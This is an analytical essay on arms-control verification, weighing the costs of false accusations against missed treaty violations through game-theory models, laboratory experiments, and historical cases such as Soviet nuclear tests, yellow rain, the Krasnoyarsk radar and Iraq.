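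Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found another paradox: a country will use verification technology less often when the technology is better. The deterrence condition suggests how this can happen. With the payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 and no false accusations, the overall chance of detection has to reach 50 per cent to deter cheating. A government has to inspect about 83 per cent of the time if inspections find 60 per cent of violations, but only about 56 per cent of the time if they find 90 per cent. Fewer inspections are therefore poor evidence that a government has lost interest in verification.

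*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) gives a further reason to worry about false alarms. It models a defender, such as a country facing cyberattacks, that can't be sure whether an attack has happened or who was behind it. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. In this model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. A false alarm can lead the defender to punish the innocent, and because any alarm might be false, the defender also hesitates to act on true ones.

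In Baliga and colleagues' model, better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to trace, because a defender holds back when it might be blaming the wrong party. In 1998, for example, American investigators at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, when the culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel. Misattribution matters less for a treaty between two states, where a hidden missile usually has only one possible owner. In the model, a defender who can commit in advance to a retaliation policy also faces fewer attacks, though the best policy isn't always to retaliate more after every signal.

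### What happens in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from court records whether real people respond to both errors, because correct convictions are nearly impossible to separate from wrongful ones (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018). The history of treaties is even harder to use. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the error rates themselves.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, had 192 students in Milan decide whether to steal 10 euros from another participant. Thieves faced a 10-euro fine, but the experimenters sometimes failed to fine a thief or fined someone who had not stolen. In the first study, 48 students each made the decision several times under different conditions.

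| Errors in punishment | Share who stole |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Half of thieves escape the fine | 81% |
| Half of honest participants pay the fine | 87% |
| Each error occurs a quarter of the time | 77% |

Both errors clearly undermined deterrence, but the size of the jump in theft is partly due to the experiment's design. Without errors, the fine exactly cancelled the gain from stealing, so any error made theft profitable on average.

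Standard theory, which Rizzolli and Stanca trace to work by Png in 1986, predicts that the two errors should do equal damage if people care only about their average winnings, because the fine is the same for a thief and an honest person. In the first study, wrongful punishment seemed to do slightly more harm, but the difference was marginally significant. The second study gave 144 new students one decision each and found a wider gap. When thieves might escape, 75 per cent stole, compared with 92 per cent when honest people might be fined.

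A further comparison suggests that this gap came from the sums at stake rather than a particular resentment of wrongful punishment. Students started with 10 euros, so an honest student who might be wrongly fined could end up with nothing, while a thief who might escape would end up with either 10 or 20 euros. The honest student was gambling with the first 10 euros and the thief with the next 10, and people tend to value the first 10 more. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to reverse this, the gap also reversed, with 94 per cent stealing when thieves might escape and 78 per cent when honest people might be fined. Once they held the expected gain in utility constant, the type of error made no significant difference.

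*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) tested cooperation, which is somewhat closer to a treaty than theft is. In the experiment, 390 economics students in Copenhagen played in groups of five, and each student had 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each point in the fund earned 0.3 points for every member, so contributions benefited the group, but each student did better by keeping the points. A fine of 60 or 80 per cent on points kept was meant to change that. Without errors, the higher fine made contributing the better choice, and students contributed 17.3 points on average.

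The experimenters then introduced one error or the other, with a probability of 25 or 50 per cent. Contributions fell by 23 to 42 per cent, and by about the same amount for both errors. The exception was the higher fine with a 50 per cent error rate, where students contributed 1.7 points less under wrongful punishment than under missed punishment. In a survey of 190 of the students, 58 per cent called wrongful punishment unfair or very unfair, compared with 45 per cent for missed punishment, but this difference hardly showed in their contributions. In nearly every condition, average earnings were lower with error-prone fines than with no fines.

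These experiments support the claim that both errors make cheating more attractive. They are much weaker evidence about which error matters more between states. The students knew the exact error rates and played for small sums, whereas governments must guess how good each other's monitoring is and may be risking their security. The two errors also had equal effects partly because the fines were equal. An accusation may harm a compliant state much more or much less than it harms a cheater, and experiments with students cannot measure those harms.

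In both experiments, a computer program imposed the fines automatically, which solved the commitment problem by design. Markussen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which a participant acted as monitor and decided whom to punish. The two errors had similar effects at first, but over repeated rounds contributions fell faster when the monitor's information could wrongly incriminate people, because monitors who couldn't trust their evidence punished less often.

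States have no outside monitor and have to punish one another. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni studied groups whose members could punish each other but were unsure who had contributed. Markussen and colleagues report that in this experiment and two similar ones, poor information significantly reduced cooperation and often left people worse off than if punishment had been impossible.

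## Why do the two errors carry different political costs?

The students in Milan and Copenhagen paid the same fine whether or not they deserved it, but between states the two errors do different kinds of harm. After a false accusation, the accused government sees a rival arming against it for no apparent reason. After a missed violation, the deceived government may notice nothing for years.

A mistake about a rival can be hard to contain because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder who puts bars on the windows worries only burglars, but when Britain built a navy large enough to protect its trade, that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Two states that only want to keep what they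 have can therefore end up arming against each other, and a monitoring error can start the process.

### Three routes to an arms race

In the earlier example, a state has exactly 100 missiles but its rival counts 110. The rival publicly accuses it of a breach and builds 20 more missiles to be safe. The accused government knows it has complied. The charge could be an honest mistake or an excuse to build missiles the rival already wanted, and the second explanation is safer to plan for. So the accused state also builds more missiles and exceeds the limit, which makes the false accusation look correct.

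Protesting another state's arms may not help, because, as Jervis points out, leaders who think their own peaceful intentions are obvious tend to treat any objection to their arms as a sign of guilt. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that a nation which felt threatened by the treaty should remember the Biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Once objections are treated this way, each side regards its own arming as justified retaliation and waits for the other to apologize. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, note that this can happen even when nobody disputes the facts. In 1914 the Allies thought the war began when German troops crossed into Belgium, while the Germans thought it began when Russia mobilized.

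Unresolved doubt about compliance can start an arms race even if no one makes an accusation. A government that can't see inside its rival's factories may take precautions, perhaps by acquiring a weapon that the treaty doesn't cover. The rival may then respond with new weapons of its own because it doesn't know that doubt led to the first one.

Very little doubt about a rival's intentions may be enough to start an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* models two players who decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every type of player would prefer that both hold back, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a player is a type that arms regardless. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which an arms race is certain.

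A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 5 per cent of states always arm, and that the rest differ in how much risk of facing an armed rival they can bear, spread evenly from no risk to complete certainty. Peaceful states that can't bear a 5 per cent risk will arm, which brings the total to 9.75 per cent. That is too much for some states that could bear 5 per cent, so they arm as well, and the total reaches 14.3 per cent. The process continues until every state arms, although 95 per cent of them would have preferred that nobody did. It continues only if each increase raises the risk above what some of the remaining peaceful states can bear. If all the peaceful states could bear a 10 per cent risk, none of them would arm and the total would stay at 5 per cent.

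The harm from a missed violation builds more slowly. Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and the cheater hides 20 extra each year. After five years it has twice as many as the treaty allows, but there is no arms race yet because the other side doesn't know it has fallen behind. The race begins when the deceived government finds out and tries to make up five years of production at once, without knowing what else it has missed.

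A government that discovers it missed a violation will be quicker to suspect another, so its next false alarm is more likely to become a false accusation.

If nobody discovers the violation, there may be no arms race. The cheater keeps its advantage, which may matter a great deal or very little.

### Who pays, and when

| | False accusation | Unresolved doubt | Missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
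| Who pays first | The accused state | The state that arms as a precaution | The deceived state |
| When | At once | Gradually | When the cheater uses its lead, or on discovery |
| What the public sees | The accusation, but seldom proof that it was wrong | Rising military budgets | Nothing, and then an obvious failure |
| Can the state undo it? | Often, if it withdraws the charge before the other side arms | Usually, if it gets better access | Only if it has time to catch up |

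The accuser also suffers in the end. Jervis argues that when a state reacts quickly and severely to a rival's arms, the price of its own weapons matters less than the lost gains from cooperation and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars.

A false accusation does not immediately change the military balance, so in principle the accuser can retract it. In practice the accuser may not have long to do so, because any missiles the accused state builds in response will change the balance no matter who was at fault. The two governments can still stop retaliating without agreeing about the past. Herrera and Kydd describe how China and the United States punished each other after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, then returned to cooperation without ever agreeing on who had done wrong.

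How well a state can recover from a missed violation depends on how vulnerable it is. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable political system, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had powerful neighbours on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time it could be sure of an aggressor's intentions.

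### Which mistake do leaders get blamed for?

When a missed violation comes to light, the public can see the mistake. A false accusation may never be recognized as one, because if the agreement collapses and both sides arm, nobody can prove that the accused state would have kept its word. Leaders therefore have a reason to fear being deceived more than they fear accusing wrongly.

Some historical evidence supports this. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis considers this policy well designed for avoiding needless conflict with a peaceful Germany, but Germany was not peaceful, and the policy "helped destroy Europe". Those leaders have been seen as gullible ever since.

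Politicians have also treated the fear of being cheated as an acceptable reason to refuse a treaty. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of SIPRI's Cold War study, recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, though he must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Reagan administration officials called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, but according to one analysis that SIPRI quotes, many of them opposed any such agreement. Using verification as a pretext makes sense only if the public finds the fear of cheating convincing.

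A government that makes a false accusation can often rely on its own public to take its side. Herrera and Kydd observe that national groups tend to prefer accounts of the past in which they look good and others are responsible for bad outcomes.

Some evidence supports the opposite view. The Copenhagen students were more likely to call wrongful punishment unfair than missed punishment. Foreign governments may also remember false charges and distrust the government that made them. Jervis notes similar distrust of Bismarck, whose earlier aggression made other powers reluctant to cooperate with him after 1871, even though he now wanted to preserve the status quo. And a false accusation can become as visible as a missed violation if it leads to a war that exposes the truth. The American and British governments lost much credibility when no banned weapons were found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion,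 although George W. Bush and Tony Blair both won their next elections.

None of this evidence compares the two kinds of blame directly, but on balance it suggests that leaders have more to fear at home from being deceived than from making a false accusation, if the deception comes out. A leader who negotiated the treaty may still be tempted to keep quiet about a breach, because announcing it means admitting to having been fooled.

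Blame can change the threshold. Suppose the two errors would harm the country equally, but the leader expects twice as much blame for a missed violation. In the earlier seismometer example, the expected difference in blame would lower the threshold and nearly double the false-alarm rate.

### Cooperation when the evidence is unreliable

Treaties run for years, and each round of monitoring can produce another false alarm. A government therefore has to decide how to respond to an alarm and when to stop responding.

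The best-known policy for repeated dealings is tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. It works well when each side can see everything the other does. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson studied arms races between states with imperfect intelligence. Herrera and Kydd credit them with separating two sources of error: problems of control, in which a leader orders restraint but the bureaucracy does something else, and problems of perception, in which a state complies but its rival believes it hasn't.

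Either kind of error can trap two states that play tit for tat in repeated retaliation. If one state wrongly sees a violation in round 2, it retaliates in round 3. The other retaliates in round 4, and the first retaliates again in round 5. They keep alternating until another error leaves both defecting every round.

Signorino's *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (1996) found that noise that turns hostile moves into cooperative ones can release forgiving players from a cycle of retaliation, though it also leaves them open to exploitation. A missed violation may have a similar effect when two states are already retaliating against each other, because the state that misses it sees nothing to retaliate against.

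Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that have agreed to restrict output to keep prices high. A firm can't observe how much its competitors produce. It sees only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also falls if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm considering overproduction has to weigh the extra profit against a greater risk of starting a price war.

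In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low prices. The firms start a price war anyway because, if low prices went unpunished, they would have no reason to keep to their agreement.

Green and Porter's model offers a way around the commitment problem, in which successful deterrence leaves a government with no reason to act on its alarms. Firms in the model don't need to make binding promises, because each does best by competing once it expects the others to compete. The same could be true of two states that would each arm if the other did.

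The comparison is imperfect because the firms all see the same market price and so know when a price war is due, whereas an alarm about hidden missiles may be based on secret intelligence. If the accused state doesn't know about the alarm, the response will look unprovoked.

Suspending an agreement temporarily after an alarm can preserve most of its benefits. Suppose that each round has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and that both sides suspend the agreement for a fixed number of rounds after any alarm. Suppose also that, compared with mutual restraint, a state gains twice as much from a round of cheating as it loses from a round of arms racing. If the state cares about future rounds as much as present ones, a four-round suspension is enough to deter it from cheating, while a three-round suspension falls just short. With four-round suspensions,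 the agreement runs for an average of 20 rounds between suspensions, so both sides exercise restraint about 83 per cent of the time.

But people may find it hard to resume cooperation. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory and a related one, found that the players' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

### Waiting for a second alarm

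If an alarm might end an agreement for good, a government has a strong reason to wait for a second alarm before it acts. If each round has an independent chance p of an alarm, and one alarm ends the agreement, the agreement lasts 1/p rounds on average.

If it takes two alarms in a row, the average wait for the first is still 1/p rounds. The next round then ends the agreement with probability p, and otherwise the count starts again. Writing E for the expected length:

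E = 1/p + 1 + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = (1 + p)/p². The table uses the same rates as before, a 5 per cent chance of an alarm in rounds where the inspected state complies and 80 per cent in rounds where it cheats.

| What the inspected state does | Average rounds if one alarm ends the agreement | Average rounds if two in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 20 | 420 |
| Cheats in every round | 1.25 | 2.8 |
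| Cheats in every other round | 1.5 | 42 |

If the government waits for a second alarm, an agreement with a state that complies lasts 21 times as long, but a continuing violation takes about a round and a half longer to catch. Waiting may also deter continuing violations better if the state's leaders care about the distant future, because getting caught would end an agreement that could have lasted 420 rounds instead of 20.

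The improvement is smaller if false alarms tend to repeat. An innocent cause, such as a new building that looks like a missile shed, may still be there in the next round. If half of all false alarms repeat in the next round, an honest agreement lasts only about 42 rounds under the patient rule.

The bottom row of the table shows how a cheater can exploit the patient rule. A state that cheats in every other round sets off many alarms, but two in a row occur only if a false alarm falls next to a true one. The agreement lasts 42 rounds on average, and the state breaks it in 21 of them. This strategy works for violations that a state can start and stop, such as illegal tests. It is less useful for missiles in a warehouse, which are still there in the rounds between deliveries.

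The government could act on any two alarms within three rounds. It would then catch the state that cheats every other round after 4.4 rounds on average, while an agreement with a compliant state would last 225 rounds. But a state that cheated only every third round would last about 32 rounds before being caught and commit about 11 violations. A running total of alarms is harder to evade. Over 20 rounds, a state that cheats half the time sets off eight or nine alarms on average, while a compliant state sets off one.

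### Patience in the laboratory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people respond to this kind of uncertainty. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated games in pairs. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. After every round, the pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another. In the main groups, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended.

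When the benefit was 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32 per cent of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. Players were also more patient when the computer reversed some of their moves. In games with the 8-point benefit, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42 per cent of cases without errors, 77 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 66 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

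In all three groups with larger benefits, the most profitable strategy that people used overlooked a single defection. With the 8-point benefit, "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earned an expected 30 points a game, while constant defection earned 21. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the experiment in 2016.

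A player can exploit tit for two tats in the same way as the patient monitoring rule, by defecting in every other round, but hardly anyone did. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that some strategies that began with a defection would have earned 0.2 to 5.3 per cent more than the best cooperative ones, but they found no sign that players used them. Expecting the same of states would be risky, because the players had about 90 minutes and games of around eight rounds, while a government can spend years studying how its rival responds to alarms.

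One strategy that people did use closely resembles the two-alarm rule. A player using it cooperates until two consecutive rounds have each included a defection by either player, and then defects for good. With the 8-point benefit and no errors, this is not an equilibrium, because a player can defect once without consequences. It becomes one when the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent, because a single defection then leaves the player one accident away from the end of cooperation. For the same reason, the alternating cheater in the table lasts 42 rounds rather than 420.

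In these games both players knew what each had done, even if they didn't know why. Two states disputing a false alarm don't agree even on what happened. Herrera and Kydd ran computer tournaments in which the players could disagree about what had happened, and found that strategies that required atonement for past wrongs did worse than those that let the matter drop. One of the successful strategies retaliates when exploited but cooperates again after a round in which both sides have punished each other.

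Unreliable punishment still leaves groups worse off. In the experiment in *The cost of noise* (2021), groups whose members could punish one another gained 45 per cent less when the punishment was unreliable.

### When each error is the greater danger

Both errors can encourage cheating and start arms races. Missed violations reward cheating, and one can start an arms race once it comes to light. False accusations can also start arms races, and they make cheating more attractive. But one error can still be much more dangerous than the other, depending on what each side wants and how much a lead is worth.

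Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so players are tempted to cheat as well as afraid of being cheated.

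In a Stag Hunt between two states, there are few violations to miss, because neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts. The main danger is a false accusation, which creates fear that could lead both to arm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a government has to worry about both errors, but Jervis observes that states able to survive being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. They can also limit the risk by dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects.

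A missed violation becomes the main danger when a secret lead would be decisive. Suppose a cheater needs three rounds to build a force that its rival could not counter. If the rival acts on the first alarm, the cheater completes all three rounds less than 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 23 per cent if the rival waits for two alarms in a row. The average delay of a round and a half does not reflect this risk.

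*The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification could be far from perfect and still make possible an agreement not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. The weak point in this argument is also its assumption about how much a lead is worth. The paper treats the race as a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to be cheating.

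This result depends on the assumption that losing the race is only slightly worse than taking part in it (0 against 1). But the paper also assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, in which case losing could be far worse. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

| Assumption | Cost of racing against a compliant rival | Cost of trusting a cheater | Chance of cheating that justifies racing |
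|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Losing the race is worth −100 | 8 | 101 | 7% |
| Losing is worth −100, a joint race −90 and racing alone −50 | 60 | 10 | 86% |

In the second row, even a small suspicion is enough to justify racing, and a missed violation is by far the worse error. In the third row, the result is close to the original one because racing is very dangerous even for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing is this dangerous because it could lead to war or to the loss of control over the AI. Its case for tolerating weak verification depends on that claim, and a government that expected to win safely would have little reason to accept it.

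Governments can disagree about the value of a lead even when they have the same evidence about their rival. Jervis recalls the American debate over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

Leaders who believe that a lead would be decisive also make more false accusations. Jervis argues that when attacking seems easier than defending, states can't wait for clear evidence and are quicker to see hostility in ambiguous signs. More of them then arm against rivals that meant no harm. The belief can also be mistaken. Before 1914, most European decision makers expected a short war that would favour whoever attacked first, and they armed and mobilized accordingly, but trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to the defender.

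## What have the two errors cost under past agreements?

Real cases are harder to classify than the missile examples. Some accusations were partly right, and governments had often suspected the violations that historians now say they missed.

### Soviet nuclear tests

From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. Nobody can predict exactly how powerful a new weapon will be, so the treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

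The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well over the limit, but its method systematically overestimated their yields. Analysts measured the magnitude of an explosion's P waves, the compression waves that arrive first, and converted it to a yield with a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies above colder and more solid rock, so distant stations record a stronger signal from an explosion of the same size. American analysts had seen the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kt for an 80 kt American test in Alaska.

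The remedy is to subtract a "bias" from the magnitude before converting it. With that subtraction, the formula for large explosions in Evernden and Marsh (1987), *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, becomes:

log₁₀(yield in kt) = 1.25 × (magnitude − bias) − 4.95

After 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2, and whether they looked legal depended almost entirely on the bias.

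| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kt |
| 0.2 (the official American value from 1977) | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's value for Kazakhstan) | 173 kt |

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, explain where the official value came from. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that the bias existed but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. In effect, the panel accepted more risk of false accusations to reduce the risk of missed violations, and built that preference into the yield estimates. The missing 0.25 of a magnitude doubled every estimate, so anyone who compared the official figures with 150 kt was using a threshold of about 75 kt, probably without knowing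 it.

The accusers thought the correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two. Politics may well have affected the timing. But the missing half of the correction would by itself produce a factor of two, and other measurements supported the full correction. Yields estimated from surface waves, which the deep rock hardly affects, were three or four times smaller than those from uncorrected P waves. According to Evernden and Marsh, the two methods agreed for Kazakhstan if the bias was about 0.45, and a separate method based on P-wave travel times gave the same number.

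From 1981 to 1990 the American government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union repeatedly of "likely" violations. Hafemeister (2005), who was then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls the 1987 decision in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. The following year the arms control agency's director used unresolved doubt as grounds for the accusation, telling Congress that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and adding, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

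Reagan asked for new verification terms before ratification, which delayed the data exchange that could best have reduced the doubt. Under the treaty's protocol, ratification would have required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which the Americans could have used to calibrate their formula. The exchange did not take place until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

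The Bush administration softened the charge in 1990, after joint measurements in 1988 and better corrections for geology, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. Using improved methods, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with estimates above the 150 kt limit, the largest at 170 kt. All five were consistent with compliance, although Sykes could not rule out an excess of 10 per cent or less. The Office of Technology Assessment had already found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over the limit, and that about as many American tests did by the same methods. The charge was therefore probably false, and any excess was small.

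The accusation's most serious effect may have been a lost opportunity for a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a ban used the verification dispute to hold it off. Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that had its own monitoring project in the Soviet Union, but they also quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States conducted about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278. There is no sign that the accusation made the Soviet Union test more. In August 1985, after the accusation became public, the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months and invited the United States to do the same.

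### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use in Laos and Cambodia. The charge implied breaches of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making or transferring biological agents and toxins as weapons.

Much of the evidence came from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA. Refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left people vomiting blood, but no Western observer saw an attack. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, reports claims of at least 6,500 deaths in Laos and 981 in Cambodia up to December 1981. Refugees also handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots, and laboratories working for the American government reported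 fungal toxins in some samples.

In January 1982, a British defence scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. The same was true of every yellow sample that governments examined this way, at least 100 in all. The finding should have counted heavily against the charge of toxin attacks, but American officials did not drop it. At a press briefing that November, they suggested that the attackers had added pollen to help the toxin stay in the lungs, and one analyst called it a "clever, clever mixture".

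*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the evidence that discredited the weapon theory. A pollen specialist found that the pollen in the yellow spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, which would be strange for something made in a Soviet factory. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand leave their nests together and cover about an acre with yellow droppings. The bees flew too high for people on the ground to see them easily. In 1976, villagers in eastern China had also mistaken such a shower for poison from aircraft.

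Meselson and Robinson consider the allegation discredited. Tucker is more cautious and calls the episode a persisting mystery. He lists evidence that bees cannot explain, including defectors' accounts of Soviet chemical weapons and a Dutch journalist's film of an apparent attack in Afghanistan. But the samples were the strongest physical evidence, and many refugees who described attacks identified bee droppings as the poison. The accusation is probably false, though nobody has disproved every reported attack. The United States had not withdrawn it when Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2008.

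The United States took its yellow rain accusation to Congress and the United Nations. It also resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987, after an 18-year pause. No treaty yet banned owning such weapons. Reagan officials had cited yellow rain in arguing for the new weapons, but they had also cited the large Soviet chemical stockpile, which was real, so Congress might have funded the weapons even without the accusation.

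### The Soviet biological weapons programme

While defending a doubtful charge about toxins, American officials also made a stronger one about germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up a network of nominally civilian laboratories to develop weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox.

Other governments had little evidence of this until April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980. By the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was publicly saying that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme.

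The violation went largely undetected in the 1970s. In the 1980s the United States had reached the right verdict, but it did not know how big the programme was and could not convince everyone else. Meselson thought the meat explanation plausible for a time. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the outbreak in 1992, and Meselson then led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

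The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in both cases, during the same years. It was right about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain, so its general honesty or hostility was a poor guide to whether either charge was true. The yellow rain charge can't have made the anthrax charge easier to believe.

Sverdlovsk's residents suffered the most direct harm. The Soviet Union also gained weapons against which its rivals had few defences. It never used them in a major war, so nobody can say what the military advantage was worth. The United States did not restart the offensive biological programme it had ended in 1969, even after it concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating.

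### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A correct accusation from the same period had a different outcome. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help direct missile defences. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

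The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration first judged that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and later that it certainly was. The administration pressed the matter in the treaty's joint commission and made the radar an obstacle to a new agreement on strategic weapons, but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

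Hafemeister calls the radar a clear violation but not a militarily significant one, since it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The two countries argued about it for six years. The Americans had an advantage they lacked in the other disputes, because the building's location and the direction it faced were both visible from space and could be judged without special knowledge of geology or pollen.

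### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Their job was to confirm that none of it was missing, and none was.

Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. One of its methods used large electromagnets and dated from the American bomb project of the 1940s, while Western analysts were looking for more modern equipment. Several governments suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but the IAEA kept reporting that the declared material was in order, and foreign companies kept selling Iraq useful machinery.

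Inspectors discovered the missed violation because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 ceasefire terms gave them far wider access. That June they photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. They then uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people and might have produced a weapon within a few years. They later learned that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun rushing to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking.

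Iraq never got a nuclear bomb, so the missed violation did not have its worst possible consequence. Verification had little to do with that. The war that exposed the nuclear programme began over Kuwait, and the bombing missed much of the programme because the coalition didn't know where it was.

### The 2003 judgment on Iraq

The 1991 discovery also made American analysts much more willing to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons again, because they knew they had underestimated it once.

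Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. It also had to account for what it had owned. Inspectors destroyed a great deal in the 1990s but left in 1998 before Iraq had accounted for everything. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to make a full declaration, and inspectors returned.

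American intelligence agencies judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence was weak. A central source on mobile germ laboratories was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned. Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as proof of uranium enrichment were for ordinary rockets. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors conducted more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles, though they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The American and British governments took the lack of stockpiles as evidence of concealment, a response similar to the treatment of the pollen.

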